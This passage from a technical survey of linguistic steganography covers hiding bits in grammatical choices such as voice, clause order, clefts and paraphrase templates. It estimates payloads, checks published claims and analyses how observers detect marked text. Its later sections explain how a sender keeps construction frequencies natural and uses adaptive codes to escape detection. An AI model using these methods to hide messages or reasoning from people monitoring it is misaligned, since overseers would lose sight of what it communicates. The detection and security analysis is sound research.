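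Chang and Clark give no payload for the finished system, but their counts allow a rough estimate if each sentence is used to hide one bit. The 321 suitable sentences had about 1.5 natural alternatives each. Each alternative has an even chance of carrying the same bit as the original, in which case it gives the sender no new option. The sender could therefore choose between 0 and 1 in about 60 per cent of these sentences, or a quarter of all 765.

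In the remaining sentences, the original order determines the bit. A sender can handle these sentences with wet paper codes, which don't require the receiver to know which positions the sender could change. The payload could then approach 0.25 bits per sentence, close to Murphy and Vogel's 0.3.

That estimate assumes the sender can recognise every natural order. At a recall of 15.6 per cent, the classifier would find about 75 of the 478, and only half of those would supply a different bit. The payload would fall to about 0.05 bits per sentence, so a 128-bit message would need about 2,600 sentences instead of about 500. Lowering the threshold recovers some of the capacity but lets in more sentences like "There no asbestos in our products is now". A sender who checks the candidates by hand can use a low threshold and reject the bad ones.

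### At least two bits in every sentence?

Banawan and Kamel (2015), in *Hiding Information in Reversible English Transforms for a Blind Receiver*, claim to hide at least two bits per sentence in English, compared with 0.5 for earlier work on syntax, and 3.2 on average. The minimum applies to all sentences, not just suitable ones, but it comes from adding adverbs rather than reordering words or phrases.

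Their rule is that an adverb before the subject means 1 and no adverb means 0, and the same goes for the verb. "He ran" carries 00 and "He quickly ran" carries 01. Practically every sentence has a subject and a verb, and so has two places for a bit. A sentence with an object has a third. In a page of 20 sentences with three places each, a random message would put adverbs in about 30 of the 60 places.

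The program picks adverbs that often accompany the verb in Google Books, a large collection of scanned books, but a common adverb can still be wrong for the sentence. "If it rains heavily, we will stay home" is a different plan from "If it rains, we will stay home". One of Banawan and Kamel's marked sentences mentions a "slightly plaid suit" and a "darkly striped suit". Writing a 0 can do more harm, because the sender has to delete any adverb already in that place, which would turn "She nearly drowned" into "She drowned".

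The average of 3.2 bits per sentence is also estimated rather than measured. Banawan and Kamel estimate that 13.4 per cent of English words offer a place for a bit, and multiply this by 23.85 words per sentence. Adverbs account for about three quarters of the total. To count subjects, they multiply a frequency of 0.019 per cent for "he" by 43,000 nouns, as if every noun were equally common. They give the result as 8.17 per cent, but it should be 817 per cent. Their figures for objects and verbs contain the same error. With the arithmetic corrected, the text would have about ten times as many places for adverbs as it has words, so the method can't be right.

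Without the adverbs, the same calculation gives about 0.8 bits per sentence. Most of this comes from conditional and causal sentences, and the rest from swapping items joined by "and" or "or" and from moving the particle in phrases such as "try on". The 0.8 figure is probably too high, because the count of conjunctions includes "for", which is usually a preposition.

Banawan and Kamel assign four bits to a sentence saying that Alice rushed to the hospital because she had an accident. Four choices with two options each produce 16 versions. Eight turn the cause into a guess, saying that Alice must have had an accident for her to rush there. In two more, "she" comes before "Alice", so "she" seems to be another person. The remaining six differ in whether the reason comes first or last, whether it is introduced by "because" or "since", and, when the reason comes first, which clause contains the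 name. Six versions can carry 2.58 bits, or two bits with a fixed-length code.

They accept some ambiguity because they imagine two people exchanging casual messages in imperfect English. This may suit friends who can agree on a style, but a publisher could hardly mark a book this way. Their list of interchangeable conjunctions even includes "if" and "since", though replacing "if" with "since" would turn a possibility into a fact.

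Banawan and Kamel tested the scheme on readers. They took sentences from the *Huffington Post* and asked more than ten people, including English teachers and students, to rate changed and unchanged sentences on a five-point scale from wrong grammar to perfectly normal. They report that opinions of the two groups always stayed within 1 per cent of each other. In a second test, readers knew that some texts held messages but couldn't tell which.

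Banawan and Kamel don't report how many sentences the readers saw or how many bits each sentence held, and they include no table of results. Detecting a difference as small as 1 per cent would take thousands of ratings. Their description also suggests that they changed only a few sentences in each article, whereas a sender using the full payload would change almost every sentence.

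## Choosing among whole sentence patterns

Banawan and Kamel hide several bits in a sentence by combining separate two-way choices. A program can also number the complete forms of a sentence, as Chang and Clark's program does with word orders. Wai and Khine, at the University of Computer Studies in Yangon, built an early system that numbers grammatical patterns instead, using what they called a syntax bank.

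### A bank of clause patterns

The bank groups clause patterns that can replace one another. Each pattern is a string of labels, such as NP for a noun phrase, VBD for a past-tense verb and VBN for a past participle. The active pattern "NP VBD NP" is in the same group as the passive "NP VBD VBN by NP". The sender's program parses a sentence, reduces each clause to its labels, looks up the group for each clause and combines the groups. If each of *N* clauses has *M* forms, the sentence has *M*ᴺ patterns.

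The sender and receiver also share a secret number, called a seed, from which their programs derive the same random numbering. In Wai and Khine's example, "King Bruce watched the spider's movements although he faced his troubles" has four patterns:

| Code | First clause | Second clause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | active | active |
| 01 | active | passive |
| 00 | passive | active |
| 11 | passive | passive |

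To hide 00, the program writes "The spider's movements are watched by King Bruce although he faced his troubles". This moves the first clause into the present tense, but the pattern requires a past-tense verb. If the receiver's parser labels "are" correctly, it produces a string outside the set, and the receiver loses the two bits. Codes 01 and 11 require "although his troubles were faced by him", which is about as natural as "A tie was bought by me". A careful sender would use only the other two patterns, so the sentence would hold one bit.

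The prototype could switch only between active and passive, and it hid an average of about 0.6 bits per sentence. It compresses the message first, which reduces "go to Bago" to 25 bits, enough to need 42 sentences. The payload per sentence is about 35 times what the Reuters test supports, but Wai and Khine do not report how many of the changed sentences were grammatical.

They do report an average similarity of 0.85 between original and changed sentences. Their measure compares word counts *a* and *b* in the two sentences:

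similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²).

For "The nurse opened the window" and its passive, this gives 7 / (√7 × √9) = 0.88. The nonsensical "The window opened the nurse" scores 1 because it has the same words as the original. The figure of 0.85 therefore shows that the program kept most of the words, but it doesn't measure whether the meaning stayed the same.

The sender also transmits a 512-bit authentication code, which both sides can compute from the text and a shared key. The receiver can use it to check whether someone has altered the text, but not to restore a damaged message. Written in hexadecimal, the code is 128 digits long and would draw the warden's attention if it appeared beneath an ordinary letter.

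### From a bank to a paraphraser

A syntax bank offers only the replacements that somebody has programmed. In *Linguistic Steganography*, Xiang, Ou and Zeng (2024) instead used a neural paraphraser, which learns to reword sentences from examples. They claim in the abstract that their system, HISS-Stega, increases the payload per sentence while preserving meaning and resisting detection, but they give no figures there. The measurements below come from a version that Ou, Xiang and Liu (2025) rebuilt in *Promising Multi-Granularity Linguistic Steganography by Jointing Syntactic and Lexical Manipulations*. Ou and Xiang worked on both papers, so this was not an independent test.

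The paraphraser tries to match a parse template, which is a parse tree without its lower layers. For "The cat is on the mat", a four-layer template records a noun phrase (determiner and noun) followed by a verb phrase (verb and prepositional phrase). It leaves out the words and the contents of the prepositional phrase. With only three layers, "The nurse opened the window" and its passive have the same template. They differ in the fourth layer, where a noun phrase follows "opened" in the active sentence and another verb phrase follows "was" in the passive.

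To hide *k* bits in a sentence, the programs work as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a large collection of templates, divided into 2*ᵏ* bins. Each bin has its own *k*-bit code, so four bits require 16 bins.
2. The sender takes the next *k* bits of the message and selects the bin with that code.
3. The paraphraser writes a version of the cover sentence for each template in the bin. One part of the network encodes the sentence, another encodes the template, and a third uses both to write the new sentence.
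4. The program keeps the version closest in meaning to the cover sentence.
5. The receiver parses that sentence, finds the bin that contains its template and reads the code.

The receiver needs the parser and the bins, but not the paraphraser or the cover text. Because each bin contains many templates, the sender can choose among several ways of encoding the same bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of bins and so halves the number of templates the sender can choose from.

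HISS-Stega fills its bins at random, with the same number of templates in each. Ou and colleagues put similar templates in the same bin, so if the paraphraser narrowly misses the requested template, the result may still be in the right bin. With 16 random bins, a miss would land in the right one only about one time in 16. However, grouping similar templates may make a whole bin unsuitable for the cover sentence, for example if the bin contains only questions and the sentence is a statement.

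### Four bits per sentence

Ou and colleagues tested the methods on 3,000 sentences from a collection of Quora questions. The table compares three methods at about 0.33 bits per word, which for the two template methods means four bits in a 12-word sentence. A similarity of 1 means the sentence is unchanged. Detection accuracy is the share of sentences that a trained classifier correctly labels as marked or unmarked, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

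| Method | Similarity | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot translation | 0.631 | 73.8% |
| HISS-Stega | 0.676 | 73.1% |
| Bins of similar templates | 0.790 | 72.0% |

*Semantic-Preserving Linguistic Steganography by Pivot Translation and Semantic-Aware Bins Coding* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes pivot translation, which rewords a sentence by translating it into another language and back. HISS-Stega preserved meaning slightly better than pivot translation but was almost as easy to detect. The comparison needs some caution because Ou and colleagues print identical quality scores for pivot translation at two different payloads.

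Grouping similar templates improved the similarity score much more than it reduced detection. The result also depends on how the program measures similarity. The version in the table compares the paraphraser's internal representations of the templates, while two others count the edits needed to turn one template into another. Ou and colleagues cite two measures to support their claim that all three versions produce more fluent text than HISS-Stega, but at four bits both versions that count edits scored lower than HISS-Stega on those measures. One of these versions also raised detection accuracy to 77 per cent.

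Hiding fewer bits per sentence makes the method harder to detect. The first, second and fourth columns below come from Ou and colleagues, and the others are calculated from those three.

| Bits per sentence | Similarity, all sentences | Similarity, changed sentences | Detection accuracy per sentence | Sentences for 128 bits | Accuracy for the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.919 | 0.84 | 51.6% | 128 | 64% |
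| 2 | 0.871 | 0.83 | 60.1% | 64 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.81 | 65.5% | 43 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.78 | 72.0% | 32 | over 99% |

If the cover sentence's template is already in the bin that the message requires, the sender can leave the sentence unchanged. With a random message, this happens half the time at one bit per sentence and one time in 16 at four bits. The third column excludes these unchanged sentences. Similarity in that column falls only a little as the payload rises, so most of the fall in average similarity comes from rewriting more sentences.

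The figures in the last column apply to an observer who classifies every sentence and goes with the majority, assuming that the classifier's mistakes are independent and equally common in marked and unmarked text. At four bits per sentence, the sender needs only 32 sentences, but the observer will almost certainly recognise the text as marked. At one bit, the sender needs 128 sentences, and the observer does only slightly better than guessing.

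### How much of the payload comes from syntax?

Ou and colleagues also combine templates with word replacement. After the paraphraser rewrites the sentence, the program hides selected words from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from their context. The program assigns a code to each word to which BERT gives a high enough probability, then picks the word whose code matches the message.

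In their example, "there is a cat on the mat" first becomes "the cat is on the mat" and then "the cat is on the couch". The first change treats the cat as one the reader already knows about, and the second puts it somewhere else. The final sentence has a similarity of 0.76 to the original. The combined system averages 0.738 at its highest payload, so if the scores are comparable, its typical sentence is less similar to its original than this one.

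Subtracting the payload of the templates alone shows how much each part contributes:

| Setting | Total bits per word | From templates | From words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 template bits, many replacements | 0.556 | 0.249 (45%) | 0.308 (55%) |
| 4 template bits, many replacements | 0.631 | 0.333 (53%) | 0.298 (47%) |
| 3 template bits, few replacements | 0.339 | 0.249 (73%) | 0.091 (27%) |
| 4 template bits, few replacements | 0.422 | 0.333 (79%) | 0.089 (21%) |

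The combined system nearly doubles the payload of four-bit templates, and all of that gain comes from word replacements. By the automatic score, replacing words also lowers similarity less for each bit added. Going from three template bits to four adds 0.084 bits per word and lowers similarity by 0.040, while adding many word replacements to three template bits adds 0.308 bits per word and lowers similarity by 0.059. But the score may overrate replacements such as "couch", which fit the context without being synonyms. Ou and colleagues report no reader ratings that could settle this.

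The templates' share isn't purely syntactic either, because the paraphraser can change words as well as structure. To carry four bits through strict alternations, a sentence would need 16 forms with the same meaning, and few sentences have that many. In an example that Ou and colleagues use to show the problems with random bins, "why do some people like cats more than dogs?" becomes "is it true that people like cats more than dogs?" The original presupposes that some people prefer cats, while the new question asks whether people do. Some of the increase from Wai and Khine's 0.6 bits to four therefore comes from accepting changes that a syntax bank should reject.

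### When the pattern is wrong

The structure of the cat question also didn't match the requested template, scoring only 0.07 where 1 is a perfect match. A rule that turns an active clause into a passive either applies or doesn't, but a neural paraphraser is only guided by the template and may produce a different structure.

More recent paraphrasers follow instructions better. *Linguistically-Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2025) reports a model that controls 40 linguistic attributes of a sentence with up to 34 per cent less error than existing models. That still leaves most of the error, and matching a whole template is a different task from matching a set of attributes.

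Ou and colleagues deal with misses by parsing every candidate and discarding those whose templates are outside the required bin. If a bin has *n* templates and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that no candidate survives is

(1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

If each template has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that every template in a bin fails is about 3 per cent with ten templates and 17 per cent with five. Hiding one more bit per sentence halves the number of templates per bin, so it can make failures much more common. Ou and colleagues do not report how often these failures happen or how accurately the receiver extracts the message.

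As with the 2001 watermark, the receiver must also use the same parser as the sender. In "The guard saw the man with the telescope", one parser may attach "with the telescope" to the verb and another to "the man". Only the first analysis shows the prepositional phrase in a four-layer template, so the two analyses may lead to different bins.

Misreading a template does less damage than in the older schemes. Every sentence carries *k* bits, so the error affects at most those bits and doesn't shift the rest of the message. This advantage disappears if the sender skips sentences with no surviving candidate, unless the receiver can tell which ones were skipped.

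### Replacing the parser with a classifier

*Linguistic Steganography Based on Sentence Attribute Encoding* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural classifier instead of templates or parsers. The classifier is trained to label original sentences 1 and machine paraphrases 0. If a sentence already has the label the message requires, the sender keeps it. Otherwise, a paraphraser produces new versions until one gets the right label. In the paper's example, "I like strawberries best" has the label 0, so to hide a 1 the sender writes "My favorite fruit is strawberry". Each sentence carries one bit, which can't be attributed to a particular grammatical choice.

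The receiver needs only the classifier and can extract about 1,140 bits per second. But like the simple active-passive code, this code produces text with unusual proportions. A classifier that has learned its task well will label most sentences in ordinary text 1, but only about half of those that carry a message, so an observer can detect the code by training a similar classifier and counting the labels.

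Xiang, He and colleagues tested two detectors and found accuracies below 70 per cent, with recall of about 50 per cent. They conclude that the message is hard to detect, but a detector would also have recall of roughly 50 per cent if it caught every rewritten sentence and missed the unchanged ones. In a test with equal numbers of marked and unmarked sentences, a detector with 50 per cent recall and 70 per cent accuracy would flag 10 per cent of the unmarked sentences. It would therefore flag about ten sentences in a marked text of 20 sentences, and about two in an unmarked text of the same length.

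The receiver only needs to get the same label as the sender, so the classifier can be wrong about where a sentence came from. A keyed hash of the sentence could supply the bit without this trace, but later edits would be much more likely to change the bit.

### Patterns compared with generated text

Generating text with a language model still hides far more than any of these methods. In 2019, *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush) gave two bits per tweet as an example of what editing can hide and estimated that generation hides about ten times as much. The table uses more recent figures and assumes sentences of 12 words. Its figures for ADG and Discop, two generation methods, come from *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Xiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025).

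| Method | Bits per word | Bits per sentence | Sentences for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax bank | 0.05 | 0.6 | 214 |
| Original-or-paraphrase classifier | 0.08 | 1 | 128 |
| HISS-Stega | 0.33 | 4 | 32 |
| Templates and word replacement | 0.63 | 7.6 | 17 |
| ADG | 5.18 | 62 | 3 |
| Discop | 5.53 | 66 | 2 |

Discop hides almost 17 times as much as HISS-Stega and nearly nine times as much as the combined system. These ratios are approximate because the tests used different texts, and the generation methods were run with the model free to choose from its whole vocabulary. Restricting it to likely words would reduce the payload.

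Discop has a larger payload than HISS-Stega without being easier to detect. Three detectors classified its sentences with an accuracy of 50 to 51 per cent, compared with about 73 per cent for HISS-Stega in Ou and colleagues' test. The detectors were different, but the gap is large. HISS-Stega can still be used on an existing text, though its similarity score of 0.676 suggests that much of the meaning may not survive.

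Xiang, Ou and colleagues also propose CLstega, a system that hides 0.42 bits per word without changing the text. The sender retrains BERT until its predictions for selected words in the text encode the message, and the receiver uses the retrained model to read it. The message is therefore in the model, which the sender must also deliver secretly. A sender who can do that could send the message the same way, so the 0.42 bits per word isn't comparable with the other systems' payloads.

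Generation has a problem similar to the parser problem, because the receiver may split the text into different tokens from those the sender's model produced, such as one long token instead of two short ones. This can change the model's later predictions, so one wrong token may spoil much of the remaining message, whereas a misread template affects only a few bits. Of the six methods Yan and colleagues compare for dealing with this, only SyncPool both guarantees that inconsistent tokens cause no extraction errors and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

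## What construction frequencies reveal and how they limit payload

Some methods hide a message in text generated by a language model without changing the model's probabilities, so the message doesn't disturb the statistics of the text. A sender who hides a message in grammar can aim for the same result by using each construction as often as it appears in ordinary prose. This reduces the payload, because English writers strongly prefer one form in most alternations, and a choice that nearly always goes the same way carries little information.

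### How often each form occurs

*The Frequency of Major Sentence Types over Discourse Levels* (Dick and Elman, 2001) counts constructions in three parsed collections: *Wall Street Journal* articles, the Brown corpus of mixed American writing from the early 1960s, and Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers.

| Collection | Passives | Active clauses with an object | Passive share |
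|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 7,813 | 19,947 | 28% |
| Brown | 10,435 | 29,576 | 26% |
| Switchboard | 587 | 5,975 | 9% |

These counts include short passives, which can't carry a bit because they name no agent. Granger, in *The passive in learner English*, puts them at 80 to 90 per cent of all passives. If that range holds for the *Wall Street Journal*, long passives make up 4 to 7 per cent of the clauses that could appear in either voice. For the telephone conversations, the figure would be 1 or 2 per cent. The true shares are probably a little higher, since some active clauses have verbs that don't readily form a passive.

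Individual texts can differ greatly from the averages. When Dick and Elman checked 1,000 Brown sentences by hand, passives made up more than half of the constructions in some sections, including instructions for fallout shelters and a report on cutting surfaces, while some stories had no passives. *Nominalization and Alternations in Biomedical Language* reports that 29 per cent of 1,615 verb tokens in biomedical writing were passive. Without participles used as adjectives, the share falls to 20 per cent, which is also the usual rate for a verb in Granger's academic texts.

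Construction frequencies also depend on the writer and the topic. Granger counted forms of "be" directly followed by a past participle and found 1,436 per 100,000 words in expert academic prose and 1,081 in essays by American students. Among learners of English, the figure ranged from 574 for Indonesians to 1,257 for speakers of Tswana. When Japanese students wrote about a smoking ban, "be banned" made up between 20 and 47 per cent of these forms, depending on their level of English, because they had borrowed it from the essay question. An observer who compared their essays with general English could mistake this effect for a hidden message. If a language model wrote the cover text, the right comparison is with other texts by the same model on similar subjects.

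Clefts are far rarer than passives. In 49,208 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, Dick and Elman found 40 clefts that stressed the subject and three that stressed the object, or about one cleft per 1,140 sentences. Switchboard had 12 or 13 in 20,794 sentences. These counts leave out other types, such as "It was in May that the bridge closed", so the total must be higher. Differences between genres are harder to establish. *It-clefts in English L1 and L2 academic writing* found that learners used fewer clefts than native speakers, but its comparison of general and specialist writing was inconclusive. *Form and frequency of Italian Cleft constructions* warns that published counts of clefts are not comparable because they come from different kinds of text.

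The position of an adverbial clause is more evenly balanced, but it depends on the clause's meaning. Diessel (2005), in *Competing motivations for the ordering of main and adverbial clauses*, found that conditional clauses tend to come before the main clause and causal clauses usually follow it, while temporal clauses are common in both positions. Diessel's *Corpus linguistics*, a set of slides, gives the share that came first in each genre:

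| Type of clause | Conversation | Fiction | Scientific articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ("if") | 72.9% | 67% | 72.2% |
| Temporal ("when", "after") | 41.5% | 34.1% | 34.2% |
| Causal ("because") | 1.1% | 10.2% | 27.1% |

A sender can therefore occasionally put a "because" clause first in a scientific article, but a transcript of a conversation would hardly ever have one there.

### The ceiling on the payload

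Binary entropy measures how much information a choice between two forms can carry. If one form has probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy H of the choice between active and passive reaches its maximum of one bit when both forms are equally likely. Suppose that 10 per cent of switchable clauses are passive, a somewhat high estimate given the figures for long passives above. H(0.1) is 0.47, so a sender who keeps to this rate can hide at most 0.47 bits per clause.

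To get near the ceiling, the sender has to stop encoding a separate bit in each clause. The sender could instead take 50 switchable clauses and use the message to choose which five are passive. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five clauses out of 50, enough for 21 bits, or 0.42 bits per clause. But a long text with exactly five passives in every group of 50 clauses would be unusual, because ordinary counts vary. A better method is to run a compression program backwards. The program normally turns a sequence with few passives into a shorter string of random-looking bits, so in reverse it turns an encrypted message into a sequence with few passives.

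With long passives at 4 to 7 per cent, each switchable clause in the *Wall Street Journal* can carry at most 0.23 to 0.38 bits. At about 0.43 such clauses per sentence, the payload is 0.10 to 0.16 bits per sentence. A 128-bit message would take 780 to 1,310 sentences, even if every active clause with an object could become passive. The simple active-passive code would need only about 300.

Clefts add almost no payload. At one cleft in 1,140 sentences, the ceiling is 0.01 bits per sentence, so a 128-bit message would take more than 12,000 sentences. A sender who used the simple code on 50 sentences would write about 25 clefts, the number expected in 28,600 sentences of the newspaper based on Dick and Elman's count. Temporal clauses have the highest ceilings of these carriers, at 0.93 to 0.98 bits per clause. The ceiling for causal clauses ranges from 0.09 bits in conversation to 0.84 in scientific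 articles.

### What an observer can count

A sender who ignores the usual rate and makes half the switchable clauses passive gets a full bit from each. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far this departs from ordinary text. If *q* is the share of passives in the marked text and *p* the share in ordinary text, it is

D = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.1, the result is 0.74 bits per clause. (Exchanging *p* and *q* gives 0.53, because the measure isn't symmetric.) The divergence is the average evidence that each marked clause gives an observer, and each bit doubles the odds that the text is marked.

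An observer who expects five passives in 50 switchable clauses will count about 25 in a marked text. At 0.74 bits of evidence per clause, that is 37 bits, which multiplies the odds that the text is marked by more than 100 billion. The observer can skip this calculation and flag any text with 14 or more passives in 50 clauses. This would wrongly flag about three in 10,000 ordinary texts and miss about five in 10,000 marked ones. These error rates assume that the clauses are independent and that 10 per cent is the right rate of passives for the text. An innocent technical report could easily contain enough passives to be flagged.

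Yan and colleagues trace the use of information theory to define security in steganography to Christian Cachin's work of 1998. A divergence of zero is the ideal, because marked and ordinary texts then have the same statistics and an observer can only guess. A sender can also settle for something in between:

| Share of passives | Maximum bits per clause | Divergence per clause | Passives expected in 50 clauses |
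|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0 | 5 |
| 15% | 0.61 | 0.018 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.064 | 10 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.22 | 15 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.74 | 25 |

Raising the share from 10 to 15 per cent adds 0.14 bits per clause and gives the observer less than one bit of evidence in 50 clauses. The gain seems worth the risk in a short letter, but over 1,000 clauses at the same share, the evidence grows to almost 18 bits, which multiplies the odds that the text hides a message by about 200,000.

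This is an example of what image steganography researchers call the square root law. Under this law, the total payload that can stay below a given risk of detection grows more slowly than the number of cover objects (Wilson 2016, *Hashing, Pooling and Coding*). The standard deviation of the number of passives is 2.1 in 50 ordinary clauses and 4.2 in 200, so four times as much text leaves room for only twice as many extra passives. A sender who matched ordinary prose exactly would escape the law, but would need to know how likely each form is in every clause, not just on average.

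### Why the right total is not enough

Granger's figures show how much an observer can learn from the verb alone. In academic writing, "oblige" is passive 68.2 per cent of the time, "expect" 53.5 per cent, "give" 22.7 per cent and "want" only 0.8 per cent. The rate can also vary between senses of the same verb. In a study of "meet" that Granger cites, it ranged from 0 to 81 per cent.

If a sender makes half the clauses with "want" passive, each passive multiplies the observer's odds of a hidden message by about 60, while a passive with "expect" hardly changes them. Across the twelve verbs in Granger's sample, 21 per cent of all forms are passive, which gives an entropy of 0.74 bits. Knowing the verb lowers the average to 0.68 bits. The drop is small because "make", "give" and "show" supply most of the examples and have similar rates. Twelve verbs are also too few to represent the language.

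Context narrows the choice further. Lemke, Schäfer and Reich (2024), in *Information structure and information theory*, point out that what people have already said or done guides a speaker's choice between active and passive. This is the effect of information packaging, and an observer can turn it into a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of the switchable clauses mention a new agent and a familiar object, and that writers make 60 per cent of these passive. In all other clauses they use the passive 4.4 per cent of the time. The overall rate is still 10 per cent, but the entropy is now

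0.1 × H(0.6) + 0.9 × H(0.044) = 0.33 bits per clause,

down from 0.47.

A sender who knows only the overall rate will scatter the passives at random. Fifty clauses then contain the expected five passives, but in the wrong places:

| Context | Clauses | Passives in ordinary text | Passives scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent, familiar object | 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Any other | 45 | 2 | 4.5 |

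The divergence is 0.11 bits per clause. The odds rise by a factor of about 50 after 50 clauses and several million after 200, even though the total number of passives is exactly right.

Length and animacy also help predict which construction a writer will choose. English writers tend to put long phrases late and to make people the subjects of their sentences. "The nurse was bitten by a dog that had escaped from the yard next door" satisfies both preferences, and the active version satisfies neither. A sender who uses the active here to encode a 0 makes an unusual choice, even though actives are more common overall. Each added clue either lowers the average entropy of the choice or leaves it unchanged.

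The ceiling for clause position is also too high. According to the Interdisziplinäres Zentrum für Kognitive Sprachforschung, a research centre in Munich, a hearer can misinterpret the main clause when the conditional clause comes last. In "Everybody leaves the building if the alarm sounds", the first four words sound like a plain statement of fact. Conditional clauses therefore come last only when the main clause signals the condition, perhaps through its verb ("The bridge would have collapsed if …"), or when the conditional is an afterthought or a comment on the act of speaking. If an observer can recognise these cases, the position of most conditional clauses carries much less than the 0.84 to 0.91 bits that their frequency suggests.

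A program that predicts the form of a clause can help estimate the remaining entropy, but its accuracy can be misleading. When 10 per cent of clauses are passive, a program that always predicts "active" is right 90 per cent of the time without using the context. The predicted probabilities for each clause are more useful to a sender, who can use them to hide the message where both forms are plausible and leave the other clauses in their natural form.

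### Testing whether anyone can detect the message

An observer could start checking for the simple active-passive code by counting "by" phrases. In the *Wall Street Journal*, making half of all switchable clauses passive would raise the share of passives that name an agent from 10–20 per cent to about 60 per cent. This test works even in a technical article, where many passives would not be suspicious, because most ordinary passives there also have no agent. It also takes much less work than deciding which clauses the sender could have switched.

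Wilson complained in 2016 that research on hiding messages in text rarely tested security and often confused it with fluency. A reader may approve every sentence of a marked text without noticing that it has too many passives. Wilson's system, CoverTweet, rewords tweets using a large database of paraphrases, and the sender picks out the fluent versions. He tested it on human judges and then built an automatic attack that measures about 200 features of each tweet and pools the evidence from all of a user's tweets to identify suspicious users. Human judges took about 36 seconds per tweet, and Wilson estimated that checking all of Twitter by hand would require 600,000 people.

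The automatic attack was powerful until the introduction of adaptive embedding, which gives each possible change a penalty and uses a code to avoid changes with high penalties. To apply this to voice, a sender could represent three clauses as *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃*, with 0 for active and 1 for passive. The receiver reads two bits, *x₁* XOR *x₃* and *x₂* XOR *x₃*. If all three clauses are active, the result is 00. To hide 11, the sender can make either the third clause or the first two passive. If changing the third would produce the awkward "A new pump is wanted by the team", the sender changes the first two instead. The receiver doesn't need to know which clauses the sender considered changing.

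Wilson found that CoverTweet with adaptive embedding was secure against both the human judges and his attack. This supports using such codes, but it doesn't show how well they would hide a change of voice. CoverTweet swaps words and phrases, and an attack designed for those changes may overlook an excess of "by" phrases. A different attack might also do better against CoverTweet, and Wilson expected later work to beat his methods.

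Ou and colleagues' tests of secret templates come closer to syntactic hiding, but their classifier may have recognised the paraphraser's vocabulary rather than its grammar. It also judged each sentence separately, which makes frequencies hard to exploit. In the example with passive rates of 50 and 10 per cent, an observer who sees one clause and calls it marked if it is passive will be right only 70 per cent of the time, but an observer who counts the passives in 50 clauses will almost never be wrong.

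Yan and colleagues review 60 neural-network methods of detecting hidden messages. The usual test material is film reviews, tweets and news. Detectors built on pretrained models, especially BERT, have gradually become the most common, while those that use large language models are recent and still little explored. Researchers often use neural detectors to evaluate generated text, where the message affects the choice of words throughout. A detector trained on that material could pass a newspaper article with five times the normal number of long passives, because voice was never a useful clue in its training. Passing would therefore be weak evidence that the article is safe from an observer who counts constructions. It would be fairer to train the detector on whole articles before and after the sender changed their syntax, then test it on unseen articles from the same newspaper.

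## What rewriting does to the hidden bits

A sender hides bits by choosing between sentence forms that have the same meaning. A person or program that paraphrases the text can change those forms while keeping the meaning, which can erase the bits.

Rewriting can damage a message in four ways:

| Damage | Marked text | After rewriting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A form flips | The window was opened by the nurse. | The nurse opened the window. | One bit is wrong |
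| All forms become alike | Some sentences active, some passive | Every sentence active | The whole message is gone |
| A carrier vanishes or appears | The window was opened by the nurse. | The window was opened. | Later bits move by one place |
| Sentences split, merge or change places | The crew went out when the rain stopped. | The rain stopped. Then the crew went out. | Carriers vanish or the bits change order |

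A carrier can vanish even if the paraphraser keeps the structure of the sentence. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), a study of how rewording affects the test scores of language models, describes a program that changes the voice of a sentence only under certain conditions. An active sentence must have an object, and it can't have "it" as the subject or "have" as the main verb. A passive sentence must name its agent.

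If a sender and receiver used these rules, an editor would remove a carrier by changing "The storm damaged the bridge" to "It damaged the bridge", or "The company owns two ships" to "The company has two ships". Changing "The window was opened" to "Someone opened the window" would add a carrier that the sender never used.

### How often do paraphrases change the grammar?

No study seems to have counted how many marked sentences change voice, move a clause or lose a cleft when a language model paraphrases them. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from pairs of existing sentences.

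Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó's *ETPC* presents 5,801 pairs of short news texts, 3,900 of which have roughly the same meaning. Linguists labelled the differences within each pair by type. In one pair, a federal magistrate "ordered him held without bail" in the first text, and Zuccarini "was ordered held without bail Wednesday by a federal judge" in the second. This is an example of diathesis alternation, which covers the switch between active and passive and a few similar changes.

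The percentages below are shares of all labels in the 3,900 pairs. They don't show how many pairs contain each change, but *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) lists 468 changes of subordination and 161 of diathesis for the collection. Both numbers fit the percentages if the pairs have about 22,000 labels in total, which gives the estimates in the last column. (The printed subtotal for syntax implies only 131 changes of diathesis, but that number fits less well.)

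| Type of change | Share of labels | Estimated changes per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Diathesis alternation | 0.73% | 4 |
| Subordination and nesting | 2.14% | 12 |
| Change of order | 3.89% | 22 |
| Replacing a word or name with a similar one | 25.42% | 143 |
| Adding or deleting something | 25.94% | 146 |

The rows for subordination and order don't show how often clauses move, because both cover other changes too. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a change of order as any reordering, from single words to whole sentences. Its subordination changes include subordinate elements that appear in only one of the two texts, as well as those that have moved. Clefts have no separate type. A lost cleft would probably count as a change of "syntax/discourse structure", a mixed group with 1.39 per cent of the labels.

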